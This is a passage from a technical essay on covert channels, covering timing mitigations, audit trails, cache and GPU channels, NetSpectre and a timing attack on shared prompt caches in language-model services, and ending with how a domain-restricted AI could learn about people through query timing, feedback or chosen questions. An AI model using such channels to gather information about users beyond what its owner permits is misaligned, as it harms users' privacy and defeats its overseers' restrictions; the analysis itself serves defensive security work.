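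The Pump sits between the two sides and handles them separately. It delivers messages to High and records how long High takes to acknowledge each one. It acknowledges Low's messages itself, after a random delay, and sets the average delay so that Low waits about as long for an acknowledgement as High has recently been taking. The average length of the random delay is

A = H − O − p·s.

H is High's average time per message over its last m messages, p is the probability that the buffer is full, and s is the average extra wait when the buffer is full. If High has averaged 10 milliseconds per message, the overhead is 1 millisecond, and the buffer is never full, the random delay averages 9 milliseconds.

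Matching the averages keeps the buffer from filling up, because Low then sends messages no faster than High removes them. It also barely slows a system that isn't leaking data, because even without this limit, Low could not have outpaced High for long before the buffer filled.

The delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common but there is no maximum. Kang and Moskowitz explain that a maximum would let High signal without noise. If the random delay could never exceed 20 milliseconds, for example, Low would know that High had caused any longer wait.

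The Pump also survives crashes if it keeps its buffer in permanent storage and numbers the messages. Low resends any message that isn't acknowledged, and the Pump uses the numbers to detect duplicates.

Kang and Moskowitz considered how a Trojan horse might attack it. High could acknowledge m messages as fast as possible to lower the average, stop so that Low fills the buffer, and then send a signal with its next acknowledgement. But the long pause raises the average again, so High must repeat the whole cycle before it can send another clear signal. Each cycle takes at least 2m + 1 times as long as High's fastest acknowledgement. If High keeps signalling without repeating the cycle, the signals are slow and noisy.

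They concluded that the capacity is at most 1/(n·O), where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold, if m is at least n. With an overhead O of one millisecond and a buffer for 1,000 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 1. If that is still too much, the Pump can lengthen its delays as the buffer gets close to full.

Part of the argument for this limit is informal. High could also signal by slowly changing the average, without filling the buffer. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse this attack and wrote only that they felt the limit still held. Their reasoning also seems to assume that each cycle carries at most one bit. But High could choose among many waits, and Kang and Moskowitz relied on noise to make them hard to tell apart, without calculating how many Low could still distinguish. In practice, the Pump also needs a maximum delay so that Low does not wait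 forever, and this maximum brings back the noiseless signal, though perhaps a very slow one.

*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extends the design to a network, where it must also control congestion, share capacity fairly and withstand denial-of-service attacks.

People's feedback to an AI is like the Pump's acknowledgements. When the AI sends up an answer, it can learn about people from whether and when they accept it.

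### Predictive mitigation

In 2010 Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed a method that limits how total leakage grows, which is closer to a leakage budget than anything described above. A "mitigator" holds a program's outputs and releases them at times it has predicted. As long as an output is ready at every predicted time, Low learns nothing new from the timing. If an output isn't ready, Low can see that, and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

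A simple version shows why the leakage grows slowly. Suppose the mitigator starts by releasing an output every millisecond and doubles the interval after each miss. The k-th miss cannot happen until at least

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 milliseconds

have passed, so there can be at most 26 misses in the first day. Low learns only when the misses happened. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so it takes about 26.4 bits to specify the time of one miss, and the day's total is at most about 690 bits. By the same calculation, the total for a whole year is at most about 1,190 bits. A channel of 1 bit per second would leak 86,400 bits in a day and 31.5 million in a year.

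The total grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the time, so the long-run rate is zero. As with other zero-capacity channels, this doesn't protect a short secret. A bound of 690 bits would allow ten 64-bit keys to leak, and much of the leakage can happen early. The mitigator can enforce a tighter bound, but the system then loses more speed.

The delays mainly affect honest programs whose running times vary. In the simple version, 26 misses would leave more than 18 hours between outputs. In 2011, Askarov, Zhang and Myers reduced this problem by letting the predictions depend on any public information, such as the type of request sent to a web server. A request of a slow type then no longer counts as a miss, and the bound on leakage is also tighter.

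The mitigator works regardless of why a program's timing varies, so it also covers causes that a search for channels has missed. But it controls only the outputs that pass through it, so a Low process on the same processor can bypass it by timing its own use of a shared cache.

### Time protection in seL4

Partitioning the hardware is a way to stop that kind of measurement. Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser built this into seL4, a small kernel, in 2019. They called it "time protection", by analogy with the memory protection that keeps programs out of one another's data. seL4's C code already had a computer-checked proof of noninterference, but that proof did not cover timing.

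Time protection divides large shared caches among security domains (here, levels) by giving each domain only memory that maps to its own part of the cache. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because a shared copy would leave traces in the cache. The smaller caches inside a processor core are not practical to divide, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches domains. Clearing takes longer if the last domain changed a lot of data, which would be a signal, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next domain. It also holds back a domain's device interrupts while another domain is running, which deals with the problem Mantel and Sudbrock described.

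These steps closed most of the channels that Ge and colleagues tested on Intel and Arm processors, with a small loss of speed. Some leakage remained because the processors had no reliable way to clear everything that affects timing. Other researchers have since added an instruction to do this to an open-source processor design. Time protection also cannot divide the capacity of a memory bus on ordinary hardware, so closing the channel that Hu slowed would still require running only one domain at a time across all of a system's processors, as in the mode Gligor proposed for multiprocessors.

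By 2023, Robert Sison, Scott Buckley and colleagues had a computer-checked proof that time protection prevents these leaks in a general model of an operating system. The proof did not yet cover seL4's code. It also assumed that the kernel could divide or clear every part of the hardware that affects timing, which the processors tested in 2019 did not allow.

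## Auditing use and testing the controls

A covert channel still works after developers slow it, so the Orange Book also required a way to record its use. Gligor treats this as deterrence because people who could use the channel may decide not to if they expect to be caught. The records therefore have to reveal every use, since an attacker who knows of a gap will exploit it. They also have to avoid false alarms, or administrators can't tell a leak from ordinary work.

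### What a record has to contain

The audit trail has to identify the channel, the sender and the receiver to expose a leak. An auditor therefore needs one record showing that a High process altered a particular variable and another showing that a Low process viewed it. With both records, the auditor can also estimate how much information leaked. In the directory channel, for example, each attempt to remove a directory carries at most one bit, so 400 attempts leak at most 400 bits.

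The usual audit records of the time gave the process, the object it acted on (such as a file), the security levels of both, the operation, and the result (success or error). They lacked a necessary field, the name of the shared variable. Many operations use several such variables, so knowing the operation isn't always enough to identify the variable.

The Unix operation "creat", for example, checks the supply of free file records, the lock on the file and the table of open files in turn. Shieh found that a single call can both alter and view all three.

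| Result of "creat" | What the caller learns | What an ordinary record tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Success | All three checks passed | Nothing about whether the caller was sending, receiving or just making a file |
| No free file record | The file records have run out | The caller viewed the supply of file records |
| File locked | The first check passed, but the file is in use | The caller viewed the lock |
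| Table full | The first two checks passed, but the table is full | The caller viewed the table of open files, or possibly the inode table, which can produce the same error |

Successful calls are the hardest to interpret. High may call "creat" to take the last entry in a table, Low may call it to find out whether an entry is left, and an innocent user may just want a file. If the calls succeed, all three leave the same kind of record, which omits the details of the call and the state of the system at that moment that would tell them apart. Gligor concluded that the system has to record the variable whenever an operation associated with a channel succeeds.

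Even then, a Trojan horse can disguise its message. An auditor can safely dismiss only an unbroken string of 0s or of 1s as noise, because it carries no information. Suppose High sends a 0 by using up the file records and a 1 by filling the table of open files. Low calls "creat" each time and always gets an error. An auditor who sorts the errors by variable sees one unbroken string for the file records and another for the table, and may dismiss both. But Low reads the message from the order in which the two errors arrive. To catch this, the auditor has to infer, as Low does, that a full table means file records were available. Adding those results to the file-record string breaks it up and reveals the signal.

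### The audit tool for Secure Xenix

Shieh and Gligor (1990), in *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, argued that an audit system that met only the Orange Book's minimum requirements would miss many uses of storage channels, and that catching them all would take major changes to its design and code. They described a tool for Secure Xenix, in operation since July 1989, and gave examples of the missing fields for channel variables and how the system should fill them in. In their experiments, the tool detected all use of storage channels and raised no false alarms.

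That is a strong result, but Secure Xenix was a favourable case. Its developers had already searched the source code for channel variables and the operations that use them, and such a tool can only watch variables that someone has listed. "No false alarms" presumably means that every alarm corresponded to a real use of a channel, not that the program meant to send something, since no record can prove intent. Shieh and Gligor (1997) wrote in *On a Pattern-Oriented Model for Intrusion Detection* that an audit trail may show only a potential flow of information. Whether information really flows depends on the operation, the details of the call and the state of the system. The extra fields supply some of that context.

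Auditing can also hurt performance, though the Orange Book's guideline assumed that it would not. A Multics Technical Bulletin, *Security Auditing*, warned that recording all the required events for all users all the time would place a very large burden on the system, so it called for letting each site choose which users and events to audit. Multics already audited several covert channel events, and the bulletin called for adding every channel that the analysis had found.

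Adding the variable increases this burden because the system needs it most for successful calls, and programs successfully open and create files all the time. Recording only heavier use can reduce the volume. The list of *Auditable events* for UNIX System V Release 4.1 Enhanced Security includes one event for covert channels above a threshold and another for every occurrence of such channels. A threshold saves space, but a slow or brief leak may stay below it.

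Someone also has to analyse the records. Shieh and Gligor noted in 1997 that real-time analysis is often impractical because it slows the system so much. Later analysis can still identify the people responsible, but it may come too late to protect a short secret such as a session key.

### What the records cannot show

The auditor generally can't recover what leaked, because a Trojan horse can encrypt the data before sending them. Encrypted data look random, so the auditor can't distinguish them from noise. The 400 attempts in the directory example might have carried six encryption keys or nothing. An owner who wants to be safe has to replace every secret that the High process could read.

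Innocent use makes some channels harder to audit than others. The directory channel is relatively easy to audit because two processes have to keep creating, filling and removing directories in a way that few legitimate programs would. The process-number channel is much harder to audit because every user starts processes all day. Gligor suggested that attackers might therefore prefer noisy channels like this one to the directory channel, where they would face no interference but a greater risk of detection. If so, auditing the easy channels may partly shift leakage to ones that are harder to audit.

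Some timing channels are impractical to audit. When High signals through a shared memory bus, it does so with ordinary memory references. Programs make millions of these per second without calling the TCB, so software has no event to record. Recording each reference would also overload the bus.

Even for storage channels, the Orange Book required only that the system be able to audit them. An administrator could leave auditing off without affecting the system's rating. As Gligor acknowledged, this limits auditing's value as a deterrent, since a Trojan horse's author has little to fear if the system isn't recording the channel's use.

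### Looking for statistical traces

An auditor who can't attribute single events to a channel can still look for unusual patterns across many events. Shieh and Gligor compared two approaches to intrusion detection in general. A detector that searches for known patterns can't detect an attack that nobody anticipated. A statistical detector builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it can catch new attacks, but it adapts poorly when people legitimately change their habits, such as by starting to use a new program.

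Much of the later work on statistical detection concerned computer networks, where a sender can signal by varying the gaps between packets of data. In 2007, Steven Gianvecchio and Haining Wang tried two tests based on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. One measured the overall mix of long and short gaps, and the other measured how well the preceding gaps predict the next one. They needed both because a careful sender can copy its gaps from real traffic, so that the mix looks normal, but the gaps no longer follow the order of real traffic, where packets tend to come in bursts. Together, the tests detected every type of channel that Gianvecchio and Wang tried.

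They set the alarm level so that about 1% of samples of ordinary traffic would trigger it. If a network produces 10,000 samples a day and one contains a covert message, the detector raises about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. A stricter alarm level would reduce the false alarms but miss more covert messages. These measures also need many gaps to be reliable, so a sender with only a few dozen bits to leak may finish before the detector has enough data.

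A statistical alarm is much weaker evidence than the Secure Xenix tool provided. The tool could identify a variable and the two processes that had used it, but the alarm only gives someone a reason to investigate.

### Measuring the channel again

Auditing monitors a system for leaks while it is in use. Before that, developers had to show that their controls worked. They could calculate their original estimate of a channel's bandwidth, but they had to test a control by taking measurements with it in place.

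The National Computer Security Center published advice on this a few months before its guide to covert channels. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation in Trusted Systems*, divides a test plan into three parts:

- The test condition states what the developer expects. For a channel that the developer has closed, no information should get through. For one that the developer has slowed, the measured rate should be below a predicted limit.
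- The test data describe the set-up, the message, the encoding, the length of any delays and the expected result.
- The coverage analysis explains why the test is enough to cover every way of using the channel.

The plan also has to describe the hardware and software, including the processor, amount of memory, disk drives and operating system version, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the configuration exactly. The Center's evaluators could then repeat the developer's tests or add their own on the same configuration.

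Gligor's worked example tests the directory channel in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 Model 80. The operator logs in at Low and starts the receiver, then logs in at High and starts the sender. The two processes use four directories at once, so they need only one round of setup and synchronization for every four bits. The sender transmits the letter "c", which is 01100011 in ASCII. Removing an empty directory takes 180 milliseconds, while trying to remove a non-empty one takes 3,020 milliseconds because the system deliberately delays the error.

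| | Rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Predicted without the delay | 2.8 |
| Predicted with the delay | 0.566 |
| Measured with the delay | 0.5 |

The control passes because the measured rate is below the predicted limit, but a sender could still exceed that limit. The test message has four 0s and four 1s, whereas the best sender would use fewer of the slow 1s. Millen's method gives that sender a rate of about 0.744 bit per second, 31% above the limit the test was supposed to confirm.

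A poorly written test also makes the pass condition easier to meet, because a slow sender lowers the measured rate and makes the control look more effective. The test of fuzzy time on the VAX kernel had the same weakness. To show that a channel can't exceed the measured rate, developers still need to calculate its capacity, using times they measure after adding the delay.

The eight-bit message was also too short to show how much the rate varies, since sending it at 0.5 bit per second takes only 16 seconds. Nobody measured the channel without the delay, because the delay was built into the system and the auditor could not switch it off. The apparent fivefold improvement therefore compares a measurement with a prediction. Adjustable delays, which Gligor recommended for other reasons, would have let the testers measure both cases.

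### Covering every path

One successful test shows only that the control works for one pair of operations. If ten operations can alter a variable and ten can view it, they form up to 100 channels, and if the developers forget to add a delay in one place, some of those channels will still run at full speed. Gligor estimated that testing every pair on a Unix-like system would take about 3,000 test plans and programs, many of them redundant.

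Gligor called this clearly impractical and proposed testing one pair for each channel, then analyzing the code to show that the same control covers all the others. This is easy for the directory channel, because only one operation, "rmdir", reads the variable. For a variable that many operations share, the assurance comes mostly from the analysis. If that analysis relies on the same list of paths as the original search, any path the search missed will have neither a delay nor a test.

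The developer also had to retest the TCB after any change to make sure that it kept its security properties. A new release needed either a fresh evaluation by the Center or a "rating maintenance" evaluation by the developer. Gligor expected most changes to go through rating maintenance, which made the developer responsible for the testing and all its documentation.

Audit mechanisms also need testing, and the most direct method is to use a channel and see whether the records reveal it. DeJong (1995), in *A study of covert channels in a trusted UNIX system*, did this with Sun's Trusted Solaris 1.1. The system was in class B1, so its developer was not required to look for covert channels. DeJong identified storage channels that arose because processes at different levels shared internal databases, wrote programs to exploit them, and collected the audit trails to judge whether an administrator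 could have detected the leak. A full test would also run ordinary programs that use the same operations, because an audit mechanism that flagged every call to "creat" would catch every leak through it but could not distinguish leaks from ordinary use.

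## Leaks that the evaluations missed or tolerated

### What stayed in Multics

Multics, a Honeywell operating system for large shared mainframes, earned a B2 rating in the mid-1980s with most of its known covert channels still in place. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986), Honeywell listed 47 potential channels. Six turned out not to be covert channels, and four were timing channels, which B2 did not cover. Honeywell estimated the rates of the remaining 37, all storage channels, assuming the fastest processors then available.

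| Maximum rate (bits per second) | Storage channels | Honeywell's response |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 10 | Closed, or slowed by adding noise |
| 10 to 100 | 8 | Audited or slowed |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | Audited or documented |
| Under 1 | 11 | Ignored |
| "Privileged", no rate given | 2 | Documented |
| "Generic", no rate given | 1 | Closed |

These responses closely follow Loepere's memo to the Multics developers, so the evaluators evidently accepted its lenient reading of the guideline, under which a channel of several bits per second could remain if Honeywell documented it. Elsewhere the same report describes controls on all storage channels, which seems to conflict with the table unless the system's general limiter also covered the ignored channels.

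That limiter dealt with a problem the Orange Book left out, a Trojan horse that uses several channels at once. For each process, the TCB counts all events that can carry a signal, such as a mailbox growing by a page when a message arrives, regardless of channel. After every 100 events, it checks how long they took. If they took less than a second, it writes an audit message and delays the process until its rate falls below 10 bits per second. Administrators can adjust these thresholds. Ordinary programs rarely reach them, so the limiter has almost no effect on honest users.

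The limiter gives little protection to a short secret, though. At one bit per event, a 64-bit key takes only 64 events, so a Trojan horse could send the whole key before the limiter first checked the process's speed. A process that stays just under 100 events a second never has to wait, and it could send about 8.6 million bits a day. The limiter also counts each process's events separately, so a Trojan horse that controlled several processes could presumably send several times as much.

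Honeywell took no specific action against timing channels in the scheduler and the paging system. The National Computer Security Center considered them very noisy and slow, because a Multics program knows so little about the physical machine. However, *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a memo for the system's developers, predicted that a clever code would get a usable, if low, rate out of the paging channel that Lampson had described, as long as the system was quiet. Gligor later advised developers not to count on noise from other users at all.

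Few outsiders could check these judgments. Honeywell kept its channel analysis proprietary. The evaluation report describes final reports as public documents, but according to Multicians, a website on the system's history, the government restricted this one to its own staff and contractors and did not release it for almost thirty years. The release came too late to help buyers, since the site's timeline dates the cancellation of Multics to 1986, the year of the report.

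SCOMP, also from Honeywell, met every requirement of class A1, according to the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1*. It could still have had covert channels, because the A1 rules required a justification for any channel that remained, not its removal. SCOMP's flow analysis had traced 14 unproven formulas to real covert channels.

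### The disk-arm channel

The Orange Book's requirements also depended on distinguishing storage channels from timing channels. In 1991 Paul Karger and John Wray, who worked on Digital's VAX security kernel, published a study of a channel that fit neither category well. Millen credits an earlier researcher, Marvin Schaefer, with coming up with the channel.

A disk drive reads data by moving an arm across concentric tracks, or cylinders. To save time, many systems serve requests in the order the arm reaches them. The arm keeps moving in one direction until no requests are left ahead, then turns back. In Gligor's example, Low owns cylinders 51 to 59, and the policy allows High to read them.

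1. Low requests cylinder 55 and waits for the result, which leaves the arm at 55.
2. High requests cylinder 57 to send a 1, or 53 to send a 0.
3. Low requests cylinders 58 and 52 and notes which result arrives first.

If High requested 57, the arm is moving up and reaches 58 before turning back to 52. If High requested 53, the arm reaches 52 first.

Low reads the bit from the order of two results, without consulting a clock or measuring a delay, so this looks like a storage channel whose stored value is the arm's direction. But High sends the bit by changing how long Low's requests take, which is how a timing channel works. Gligor lists it under timing channels, while Millen recalls that Wray called it a timing channel with a storage exploitation, or possibly the reverse. Wray (1992) questioned the division between storage and timing channels and discussed channels that nobody could clearly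 assign to either type. The two are hard to separate because any series of events can serve as a clock, and here each of Low's requests serves as a clock for the other.

Calling this channel a timing channel excused B2 developers from searching for it and B3 developers from making it auditable. The label could also lead developers to the wrong remedy, since a less accurate clock does not stop Low from seeing which result comes first. Gligor's remedy is to hold back all of a process's results until the disk has finished the whole queue, which leaves the disk idle part of the time.

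### From the memory bus to the AI accelerator

Gligor distinguished channels that a developer could remove by rewriting the TCB's specification from "fundamental" ones, which appear under any specification as long as security levels share hardware. The memory bus channel is fundamental. Giving each processor its own cache reduces bus traffic, but Gligor pointed out that it would not close this channel, because High and Low can fill their caches and then keep competing for the bus.

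The cache creates another channel, which closely resembles the memory channel described earlier. In the memory channel, High either loads data from disk or leaves it there, and Low times its own reading. Low's reading also loads the data, so in Gligor's version the two sides work through a long list of pages, and by the time they return to the first page, the system has moved it back to disk. In the cache channel, High loads a small block of data from memory into the cache, and Low measures time in billionths of a second instead of thousandths.

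Digital's team had anticipated this problem. In 1992 Wei-Ming Hu described a cache channel in the VAX security kernel and how to close it by clearing the cache between processes. Clearing it at every switch would have slowed the machine, so Hu proposed a scheduler that ran processes in order of rising security level. Data left in the cache by a lower level can safely influence a higher one, so the kernel needed to clear the cache only when it switched from a higher level to a lower one.

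Makers of ordinary processors did not adopt such measures. In 2005 Colin Percival showed that two programs sharing a core of an Intel Pentium 4 could communicate through its cache at about 400 kilobytes per second. Cloud computing then put strangers' programs on the same machines, and researchers measured what could pass between virtual machines on Amazon's cloud:

- In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues sent 0.2 bits per second through a cache.
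- In 2012 Zhenyu Wu and colleagues sent more than 100 bits per second through the memory bus. Modern processors seldom lock the bus, but an instruction that updates data lying across two cache blocks could still make them do so, or imitate it, and this slowed memory for every other program on the machine.
- In 2017 Clémentine Maurice and colleagues sent more than 45 kilobytes per second through a cache without errors.

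The last rate is about 1.8 million times the first, on what a customer would have considered the same service. Part of the gain came from better codes and synchronization, and part came from the hardware. Wu and colleagues explained that the older cache channels worked poorly because the two virtual machines often ran on cores that did not share a cache. Later processors had a large cache shared by all their cores, so the sender and receiver no longer had to run so close together.

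Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI, have similar channels. In 2017 Hoda Naghibijouybari and colleagues got two programs on the same GPU to communicate without errors at more than 4 million bits per second by sending many bits at once through different parts of the chip. Gligor had advised developers to consider this kind of parallel aggregation. In 2023 Sankha Baran Dutta and colleagues showed that a program on one GPU could signal through the cache of another GPU in the same machine at about 4 megabytes per second. In 2025 Yicheng Zhang and colleagues used the links between GPUs, which programs compete for much as processors on the VAX competed for the bus. Their channel carried more than 70,000 bits per second, with about 5% of the bits arriving wrong.

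| Year | Shared hardware | Measured rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Memory bus, VAX | Over 1,000 |
| 2005 | Processor cache, Pentium 4 | 3.2 million |
| 2009 | Processor cache, Amazon's cloud | 0.2 |
| 2012 | Memory bus, Amazon's cloud | Over 100 |
| 2017 | Processor cache, Amazon's cloud | Over 360,000 |
| 2017 | Caches within one GPU | Over 4 million |
| 2023 | Cache of a neighbouring GPU | About 32 million |
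| 2025 | Links between GPUs | Over 70,000 |

The experiments used different machines and methods, and each rate is only what one team achieved, so the true capacities may be higher. The table still shows two ways an estimate can go out of date. Faster hardware speeds up a known channel, and a developer can correct for this by measuring again. A new component, such as a cache shared among cores or a link between GPUs, adds a channel that was not on the original list, and repeating the old measurements will not reveal it. The Multics estimates allowed for the fastest processors of their day, but could not account for channels that later designs would add.

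### NetSpectre, a slow leak

All but one of these channels carried more than 100 bits per second, the guideline's threshold for "high" bandwidth. In July 2018 Michael Schwarz and colleagues at Graz University of Technology published NetSpectre, an attack that reads a server's memory over a network without running any program on the server. It leaked data more slowly than any of those channels but also caused concern.

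The attack relies on a flaw called Spectre. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. Suppose a server checks that a requested item number is within a list. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. If the attacker then sends a number far outside the list, the processor may briefly read memory that the request should not reach. It discards the result once the check fails, but a trace remains, for instance in the cache. A later request then takes slightly more or less time depending on the bit that the processor read. The difference is tiny compared with ordinary network delays, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement a great many times for each bit.

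Schwarz and colleagues obtained 15 bits an hour through the cache over a local network. They obtained 60 bits an hour through a part of the processor that powers down when idle and runs slowly at first when it powers up again. These rates are 0.004 and 0.017 bit per second, well under the Orange Book guideline's auditing threshold of 0.1 bit per second. At the higher rate, a 64-bit key would leak in 64 minutes, and the 33 bits that identify one living person would leak in 33 minutes.

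Intel treated NetSpectre as an instance of a Spectre vulnerability it had already acknowledged and referred programmers to the same repairs. Intel's response is good evidence that a low rate no longer excused a leak, but it does not show that anyone would have repaired a flaw that leaked only 60 bits an hour, because programs running on the same machine could exploit this one much faster.

NetSpectre also needs no Trojan horse. An attacker with enough time and a network connection can use the server's own legitimate code to send the signal, provided that the code contains suitable sequences of instructions. Part of the case for tolerating slow channels had been the difficulty of planting a malicious program and keeping it running, which a NetSpectre attacker does not have to do.

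### Shared prompt caches

Services that run language models have a timing channel much like the one through pages in memory. A model has to process a whole prompt before answering it. Many services keep the intermediate results for a while and reuse them if another prompt begins with the same words, so the second answer starts sooner. If customers share this prompt cache, one of them can learn from a quick answer that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

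Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for this in September and October 2024. They used long prompts of random letters, which no other customer would have sent. To produce a cache hit, they sent a prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same opening from a second account in a different organization. To produce a miss, they sent a fresh prompt from the second account. They collected 250 response times of each kind and reported caching only if a statistical test showed that two sets from the same distribution would have less than a one in a hundred million chance of differing so much.

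Gu and colleagues found caching in eight services. In seven of these, including OpenAI's, customers in different organizations shared the cache. OpenAI's sharing involved a model that converts text into lists of numbers, not one that writes answers. After the researchers notified the companies, at least five made changes, such as keeping each organization's cache separate. Separating the caches is the static partitioning that Gligor described for memory, and it has the same drawback, because the service has to reprocess some text that it could have reused.

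An attacker can learn a stranger's text from a prompt cache only indirectly, by testing guesses. Each test reveals at most one bit, which is whether the guess was in the cache. The test also puts the guess into the cache, so the attacker cannot test it again until the service discards it. To reconstruct an unknown letter, the attacker would have to guess it piece by piece. But if the attacker already knew the wording of a standard medical letter except for the diagnosis, and there were 1,000 possible diagnoses, at most 1,000 prompts would reveal the patient's diagnosis, even though it amounts to only about 10 bits. As with NetSpectre, the sender leaks this information unintentionally.

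### Whether the evaluations were worth it

The developers of evaluated systems did find and fix real leaks. Honeywell closed or slowed all ten Multics storage channels that exceeded 100 bits per second. From February to July 1984, the evaluation team also looked for ways to break into the system. They found few flaws, all in the code rather than the design, and Honeywell corrected them. Testing then revealed some smaller inconsistencies, so customers who wanted the rated version had to install more fixes. Digital's attempt to reach A1 led its engineers to measure the bus channel, slow it with fuzzy time, and describe the disk-arm and cache channels. The cache work came thirteen years before Percival's experiment. In these cases the analysts had recognized the danger, but the wider industry did not adopt the remedy.

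Proctor and Neumann feared that the standards' tolerance of covert channels had become a major threat to classified information, because developers could use it to excuse unnecessary flaws. They conceded that when the Department of Defense wrote the Orange Book, people believed such channels were inevitable. *The covert channel problem* (1996) noted that many systems still had processes that communicated through covert channels, despite the guidelines in American, Canadian and European criteria.

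How much these covert channels mattered depended on whether anyone exploited them. To exploit one, a Trojan horse had to find sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period to a partner program without setting off an audit alarm. For years nobody would say publicly whether this had happened. According to Millen, Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, was asked at a workshop whether any malicious party had tried to exploit a covert channel, and he answered "Yes." Millen gives no details, so the answer shows that the threat was real but not how common or successful such attempts were.

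### What became of the requirement

High-assurance evaluation was slow. The National Computer Security Center began its formal evaluation of Multics in December 1982 and published the final report three and a half years later. The team had eight members from five organizations, and the test programs totaled more than 64,000 lines. The evaluation resulted in a B2 rating, two classes below the top.

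Very few products reached A1. The usual list has three: a secure local network from Boeing, a kernel from Gemini Computers, and SCOMP. Digital's VAX security kernel would have been a fourth, but the company cancelled it in 1990, when customers were already testing it. Steven Lipner, who managed the project and had written the 1975 comment on Lampson's paper, later explained that Digital expected too few sales. Export controls limited the market abroad, and the kernel lacked features that customers expected. The planned shared memory between virtual machines, which Gray mentions, never appeared.

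The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in stages, and the Department of Defense formally retired the older standard in 2002. Early editions of the Common Criteria kept covert channel analysis as a separate requirement with three grades of thoroughness, which applied from the fifth of seven assurance levels upward. The countries using the scheme had agreed to accept one another's certificates only up to the fourth level, so the agreement never covered covert channel analysis. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to the second level.

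Version 3.1, published in 2006, dropped the separate requirement and made covert channels part of the evaluator's general search for vulnerabilities. This spares the evaluator from deciding whether a leak is a storage channel, a timing channel or an ordinary flaw. But the developer no longer has to list each channel and its capacity, and under the Orange Book that list was what let someone else check the work.

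A customer can still ask for a limit. The Common Criteria's catalogue of security functions includes one that caps the capacity of specified "illicit information flows", and whoever writes the requirements sets the maximum. Other functions remove some or all of these flows, or monitor them. The 2022 edition keeps these options, but no assurance level requires them.

The United States tried again to require covert channel analysis, this time in its requirements for separation kernels, which are small operating systems that divide a computer into isolated compartments. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B met the requirements in 2008. The government withdrew them in 2011, saying that a product's conformance was not enough to be confident that a larger system containing it would protect national security information.

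## Applying the method to what an AI learns from its inputs

In most of the leaks described so far, a secret reaches an outsider who can misuse it. With a domain-restricted AI, the receiver is the AI, and the worry is what it could do once it knows about people. Covert channel analysts had already considered receivers of this kind, though for other reasons.

### Forbidden input in the 1993 guide

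Some security policies protect the integrity of data instead of its secrecy. Each process has an integrity level that reflects how far others can rely on it, and no process may take input from a lower level. Gligor gives the example of an accounts-payable program that prints cheques. A trusted user runs it at a high integrity level, but nobody has vetted the code, which contains a Trojan horse. The policy lets information flow down, so the Trojan horse can start an exchange by sending a message to a lower-level process. That process replies through a covert channel, which lets someone with no authority over payments influence who gets a cheque.

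The Trojan horse is the receiver here, and the harm comes from what the program takes in. A domain-restricted AI is in a similar position. Although the cheque program has the higher integrity level, it corresponds to Low, the side that must not receive. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise treats integrity levels as the mirror image of secrecy levels.

Gligor's guide also shows why the policy has to come before the audit. If a policy forbids all communication between two processes, any path between them is a covert channel, but if it permits messages in one direction, some of those paths are authorized. The owner of a domain-restricted AI therefore has to decide what the AI may learn from people, including whether it may learn which problems they find interesting. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell which flows to count.

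The guide leaves out channels that only administrators could exploit, since administrators have easier ways to disclose secrets. By the same reasoning, there is little point in auditing whether an AI's developers could signal to it through a processor's cache, because they could more easily add facts about people to its training data.

Unlike the sender and receiver in the cheque example, a mathematician who submits a problem to an AI has not agreed on a code with it.

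### Leaks without a sender

Covert channel analysis covers some leaks that nobody intends, such as when Low users notice that High is busy. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* adds that such a leak is not serious if the information is secret only in name. An AI's owner might likewise decide that it doesn't matter if query times reveal users' office hours.

Without a deliberate sender, though, capacity is only an upper bound on what the AI learns. Suppose the AI can see the second at which a query arrives. Someone who sends one query a day could convey log₂ 86,400, or 16.4 bits, by choosing when to send it. Now suppose nobody is signalling, and the AI uses the time of day to guess which of two equally likely countries the user lives in. If the guess is right 90% of the time for either country, it provides 0.53 bit of information about where the user lives.

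An auditor can still safely dismiss a path with tiny capacity, but ranking the other paths by capacity may put them in the wrong order. For example, a button for accepting or rejecting an answer carries at most one bit per use, but much of that bit may be about what the person approves of.

The ceiling becomes more realistic if the AI can choose what to ask. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining candidates, would identify any living person who answered truthfully. The AI's questions supply the code, even though the people answering still aren't trying to send anything. Even an AI that cannot ask questions could vary its answers and see which ones people accept.

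### Traces in permitted text

A query's text is supposed to reach the AI, whereas its timing is a side effect. Traces of people in the text are therefore closer to what Millen calls information hiding, where the parties may talk only about certain subjects. Millen's standard example is a picture that carries a message in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel, where nobody would see the change. Similarly, a sender can sign a permitted message with one of two keys, so that the choice of key conveys a bit.

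A censor can destroy a message hidden in a picture by replacing the bits that carry it with random ones, and the picture looks the same. This works because the hidden message is separate from what the picture shows. But the traces of people in a query are often part of its meaning, so removing them may change the question.

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from comments by real Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model inferred that the writer was in Melbourne because the manoeuvre is characteristic of the city. Removing explicit personal details with standard anonymization software did not prevent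 such inferences.

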